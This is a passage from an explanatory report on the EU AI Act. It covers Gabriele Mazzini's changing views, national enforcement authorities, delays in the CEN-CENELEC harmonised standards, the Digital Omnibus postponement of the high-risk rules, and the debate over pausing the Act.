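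He also passes on a lawyer friend's suspicion that some governments might keep their authorities weak on purpose, to stay attractive to AI companies. Garicano leaves open whether this will happen. It would be a more serious form of the unevenness Mazzini described to Samila, because regular meetings can help inspectors agree on how to interpret a rule, but they cannot help when a government does not want its inspectors to act. The missed deadline does not prove that any government planned this, since the known reasons for it are more ordinary.

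Garicano quotes Mazzini as a fellow critic of the Act, but the national enforcement Garicano attacks was in Mazzini's own proposal. He is right that this part of the system cannot be blamed on the rush after ChatGPT.

CMS argues for having many authorities, though not in reply to Garicano. It says AI is becoming part of every sector, so supervising banks now requires supervising how they use AI, and the same is true of insurers, the police and makers of medical devices. A single AI regulator would have to learn all these fields or work alongside the existing supervisors and duplicate their work.

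The argument does not apply to recruitment, which had no such supervisor before the Act. CMS thinks differing interpretations are unavoidable in the first years.

Moving all enforcement to Brussels would remove the differences between countries, but the AI Office's hiring record suggests it would not solve the shortage of experts. Pooling experts within each country, as Poland intends, addresses the shortage more directly but leaves those differences in place.

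### Mazzini's alternative

In the interview with Spence, Mazzini suggested that lawmakers should have attempted less at the start. He said that if he were advising on AI policy now, he would begin sector by sector. In his view, a law for all industries had been hard to write precisely and had ended up too broad. He said it might have been more manageable to pick "very limited and clear high-risk use cases" while building a working system of governance, "testing ideas and refining approaches."

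He has changed his mind about this. In Geneva a year earlier he had presented the Act's reach across almost all sectors as one of its distinctive features, and his 2021 proposal already had that reach. He had also counted on the Act's staggered dates to give everyone time to prepare. But those dates only postpone the work. The rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III will start to apply to recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing at the same time, and a country will need people who understand all these fields.

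If the Act had started with two or three uses, the Commission could have learned which authorities coped and what guidance they lacked before adding more uses. Countries would have needed fewer specialists at first, and the AI Board could have compared how 27 authorities treated the same kind of system. Events in 2025 and 2026 support him on this point, because the Act's timetable depended on authorities that many countries had not yet designated.

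The drawback is that countries could have made their own rules for every use not on the list, which full harmonisation was meant to prevent. They might have ended up with different laws instead of one law enforced unevenly, at least until the list grew.

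## What did he expect of the technical standards, and what followed from their delay?

The Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on harmonised standards for the detail. In August 2026, when most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start, the Commission had not approved any of these standards, so even a well-staffed authority would have had little to measure a high-risk AI system against.

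Mazzini had defended this division of labour in Geneva in April 2024. According to Diplo's transcript, he said the requirements had to be somewhat abstract so that the law would not go out of date, while technical specifications could change more quickly. He knew that critics found the Act unclear, and said that some of the vagueness was deliberate but "too much of it is the result of the process", meaning the negotiations.

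### How a harmonised standard works

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes how a standard gets its legal effect:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies. For the AI Act these are CEN and CENELEC, usually written as CEN-CENELEC.
2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standard. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and they apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft.
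3. CEN-CENELEC publishes the standard.
4. The Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

A company does not have to use a harmonised standard. If it follows one that the Commission has cited, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the FAQ, this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system complies has to show that it does not.

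The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* limits the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems, and applies it only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". For example, a company that follows a standard on logging is not presumed to meet the requirements for training data. Each cited standard comes with an annex that shows which articles of the Act its clauses cover.

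### One requirement without a standard

The rules on data are an example of what is missing. Among other things, the Act requires the data behind a high-risk system to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as is necessary for its purpose.

Suppose the Portuguese company from the earlier example trained its CV-ranking tool mostly on Portuguese applications and now wants to sell it in Germany. German CVs often list apprenticeships that have no close Portuguese equivalent. The company can work out that it needs German data, but the Act does not specify how much, how to test whether the tool ranks German applicants as reliably as Portuguese ones, or how large a difference is acceptable. The company can devise its own test, document it and start selling, but any authority that asks about the test could find it inadequate.

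Without the standards, the national authorities also have to decide for themselves how to check compliance. The German authority might insist on separate error rates for German applicants, while the Polish one might accept a description of where the data came from. If the German authority orders a correction, it has to defend a method it chose itself, and the Commission has no agreed benchmark for settling the dispute if Portugal objects.

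With a standard, the German authority could start by checking whether the company had followed it. That would save work and make the two countries' decisions more alike. But a weak standard would make enforcement harder, because the authority would have to prove that a company had broken the law despite following the standard fully.

Sorina Teleanu raised a version of this problem in Geneva. She pointed out that the Act presumes a provider complies if it has trained and tested its system on data from the right setting, and asked, "how are you checking this compliance?" She guessed that certifiers would check, but recruitment software does not go through a certifier.

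Providers of biometric systems lose more, because without standards or the Commission's substitute specifications they cannot assess themselves at all.

### An early request and late standards

Mazzini told the Geneva audience that the Commission normally asks for standards once a law exists, but that it asked for the AI Act's standards while the law was still being negotiated because it knew the work would take a long time. He said the expectation was that by the time the high-risk rules applied, "things will be in place". He was speaking as a Commission official, 27 months before most of those rules were due to start.

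The Commission sent the request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a European Parliament research note updated in October 2026. In May 2023 the Parliament had not yet adopted its position on the Act, so the experts began work on requirements that could still change. An international standard for managing AI in organisations, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in 2023, but the Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act's and asked for a new one.

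The standards were due in April 2025, but by then CEN-CENELEC was working towards August. That month it said the work would probably run into 2026, as *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* reported (Kroet, 2025). Later in April, Euronews (2025) asked the Commission whether the delay would cause problems for companies, and a spokesman replied that the Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions" to guide them. The Commission did not formally move the deadline to August until June, and CEN-CENELEC missed the new deadline too.

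#### The fast track and its critics

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts and the normal working groups would then give final comments. CEN-CENELEC would also skip the formal vote and publish a draft if it did well in the public enquiry, the stage at which national members and others can comment.

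Skipping the vote would push comments from the enquiry into the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 would start preparing straight after publication. A company could therefore build its system around a first version with faults that experts had already pointed out. The Commission's check before citation still offers some protection against this.

According to CMS, critics said that a smaller drafting group and shorter steps would weaken the principle of consensus. Some of the people drafting the standards warned that the fast track was likely to seriously harm standardisation. CEN-CENELEC replied that the enquiry stayed open to everyone and that the measures were exceptional and temporary. CMS advised its clients to expect late changes and early revisions, which are a problem for a company that wants to design its product only once.

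The question of who writes the standards has also reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. An organisation preparing a report on AI standardisation met the Commission in January 2025 to ask which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the experts in JTC 21 are, according to the Ombudsman's document on the organisation's complaint. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The committee's composition matters because a cited standard largely determines what an inspector can demand.

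#### What was ready in late 2026

The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited the first harmonised standard under the Act, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026). Marcelin notes that the others were still in development that month. The subjects and numbers below come from lists on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

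| Subject | Standard | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Managing bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
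| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |

The finished standard covers a provider's internal procedures, including how it monitors a system after the sale. It would help the Portuguese company organise its work but would not answer the question about German CVs.

In late October 2025, the public enquiry on the quality management standard was due to begin within weeks, so the standard took about a year to go from enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft that enters its enquiry after the end of 2026 will probably miss the new start date for the high-risk rules, December 2027.

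General-purpose AI models have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. It refers companies to a voluntary code of practice, which offers guidance but no presumption of compliance. Mazzini's Zurich slides from August 2025 list this among the law's faults: "GPAI rules: vague, essential details left to CoP" (the code of practice). The complaint is slightly at odds with his own design, which also left much of the detail to documents outside the law. In his favour, the high-risk chapter does provide for legal protection for companies that follow those documents.

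### The postponement

The Digital Omnibus gave the high-risk rules new dates:

- Rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, apply from **2 December 2027** instead of 2 August 2026, a delay of 16 months.
- Rules for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices, apply from **2 August 2028** instead of 2 August 2027, a delay of 12 months.

According to Marcelin, the amendment gives the late standards as one reason for the change. Mazzini's expectation was therefore wrong for the original timetable, but because of the postponement, no company has yet had to meet the high-risk requirements without standards.

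That could still happen. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, from around the start of 2026, reported that several standards were expected only by April 2027. Even if CEN-CENELEC keeps to that date, the Commission must still check the standards, and companies will have less than eight months to apply them before the Annex III rules start. The Commission was drafting guidelines in case the standards were not ready. The German authority could use guidelines to decide what to look for in a dataset, but they would not give the Portuguese company a presumption of compliance.

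### What Mazzini said as the delay grew

Mazzini had told the Geneva audience that standards would be the main tool for small and medium-sized companies to comply. In the interview with Spence, probably from spring 2025, he said that without standards, start-ups and smaller recruitment-technology firms "may struggle" to meet the requirements, which could discourage them from developing new AI products. He also questioned whether the requirements were specific enough for so many different applications.

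This was a prediction, since no firm was yet subject to the requirements, but the reasoning is plausible. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to work out what "good" data means and defend their answer to an authority, while a small one would rather buy a standard and follow it.

By August 2025 he was presenting the standards as part of the backlog he had called "not ideal" in November 2024. In his Zurich slides he counted "over 70 action/follow-up items" that the Commission had to complete or oversee, besides the member states' own tasks. These items include harmonised standards, 12 powers to adopt delegated acts and 12 to adopt implementing acts (two kinds of detailed rules the Commission makes under a law), nine sets of guidelines and five templates.

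The figure includes work that was already finished. The slides list five completed items, including 135 pages of guidelines on the bans and 13 on the definition of AI. The five total about 250 pages, compared with 144 for the Act itself. This supports his point about complexity, but the figure combines different kinds of items. Some are templates, which can make compliance easier, and others are powers to adopt delegated acts, which do not have to be used.

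Mazzini does not criticize CEN-CENELEC's handling of the work in the Geneva talk, the interview with Spence or the slides. The slides list "Stop-the-clock", the usual name for a postponement, under the heading "Europe", but do not indicate whether he supported it. All three sources predate the Digital Omnibus, so they cannot show what he thinks of it.

### His call to stop the Act

On 12 September 2025, three weeks after the Zurich talk, the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* published an interview in which Mazzini went much further. Silicon Continent quotes from it in English. He said the EU should "stop it and undo what already applies—or change it substantially". He now doubted "whether AI technology should be regulated at all" and thought lawmakers should have closed specific legal gaps instead.

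The two options in the first quotation differ greatly. By then the bans had applied for seven months and the rules for general-purpose models for six weeks. Undoing them would have lifted the AI Act's ban on social scoring, though other laws might still have prevented some of it. It would also have ended the AI Office's supervision of models before its formal powers began. Changing the Act substantially could mean almost anything short of that, and he does not say in the quoted passages which changes he wanted.

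His doubt about regulating "AI technology" may have been aimed mainly at the later rules on models, since he had insisted in Geneva that the Act regulated uses of AI and not the technology itself. But his remark about legal gaps suggests a broader change of mind, because his own proposal was a general law. The Zurich slides list existing and parallel EU laws that affect AI, such as those on product liability, machinery and consumer credit. Closing gaps would presumably have meant amending laws like these, and each sector could then have worked out its own technical detail. That would also have gone further than the narrower AI law, covering a few clear uses, that he had suggested to Spence a few months earlier.

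The reasons he gave for his call mostly concern the period after ChatGPT. He described "enormous time pressure", "apocalyptic scenarios" and politicians who wanted to show voters a law before their terms ended in 2024. These reasons explain the chapter on models better than they explain the trouble with standards, because the 2021 proposal already relied on standards and CEN-CENELEC would have had to write them even if ChatGPT had never appeared.

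Erixon, who writes for the trade-policy think tank ECIPE and remembers Mazzini as a thoughtful official, makes a similar criticism in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?* He thinks the Act's problems go beyond general-purpose AI, and sees big ones in its basic legal concepts and in how a law about one changing technology can put various rights into practice.

### Would a pause have been enough?

Companies mostly asked for more time. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argues in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* that the standards are coming too slowly to be usable when the high-risk rules start. It wanted 24 more months and standards based on existing industry practice wherever possible. Silicon Continent quotes Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and author of a report on Europe's competitiveness, as proposing an open-ended pause of the high-risk phase "until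 we better understand its drawbacks".

Erixon accepts two arguments for a pause. The first is that many companies do not know what the Act means for their products, and more time could allow for clearer guidance and standards. The second is that Europe has to catch up in using AI, and confusing rules that countries may enforce differently make that harder. But he thinks a year or two would be too short for either benefit, and that delaying a law does not improve it. He also thinks improving the AI Act alone would not do much, because data protection law and other digital rules also hold companies back, so he would review them all together.

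On the missing standards, Bitkom's argument is more convincing than Erixon's. If a requirement is sound and only its technical detail is late, postponing the requirement by a year or two can solve the problem, provided the standards arrive. Erixon's objection is stronger where the requirement itself is unclear or unnecessary, because no standard can fix that.

Schrepel objects to pauses for a different reason in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2025). He argues that they expose flaws in the law's design without fixing them, and he wants the law to adapt to its measured effects. Authorities would collect data on outcomes, and lawmakers would set thresholds in advance, for example for reported incidents or small companies' compliance costs. If a figure exceeded its threshold, the EU would have to revise the law.

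This is a problem for Draghi's proposal, because the EU cannot measure the drawbacks of rules that nobody has to follow. Schrepel's plan has a related weakness, because its incident figures would depend on national authorities that barely existed in many countries. Mazzini had told Spence that the Act's success would depend partly on how quickly the EU adapted it when things went wrong. That is closer to Schrepel's view than to stopping the Act altogether.

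IAPP's *Don't abandon our values*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, concedes that companies might need a few more months before the high-risk rules start. But it argues that a long suspension would be a strategic error and would confirm the complaint that the EU is good at writing laws and bad at enforcing them.

The Digital Omnibus was mostly a delay, with some changes to the law. It gave industry less time than Bitkom had asked for and kept the basic design of the high-risk rules. It also left in place the rules that already applied and added to the list of bans. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a commentary from September, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels had only bought itself time. There was also pressure against delay. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil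 society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.
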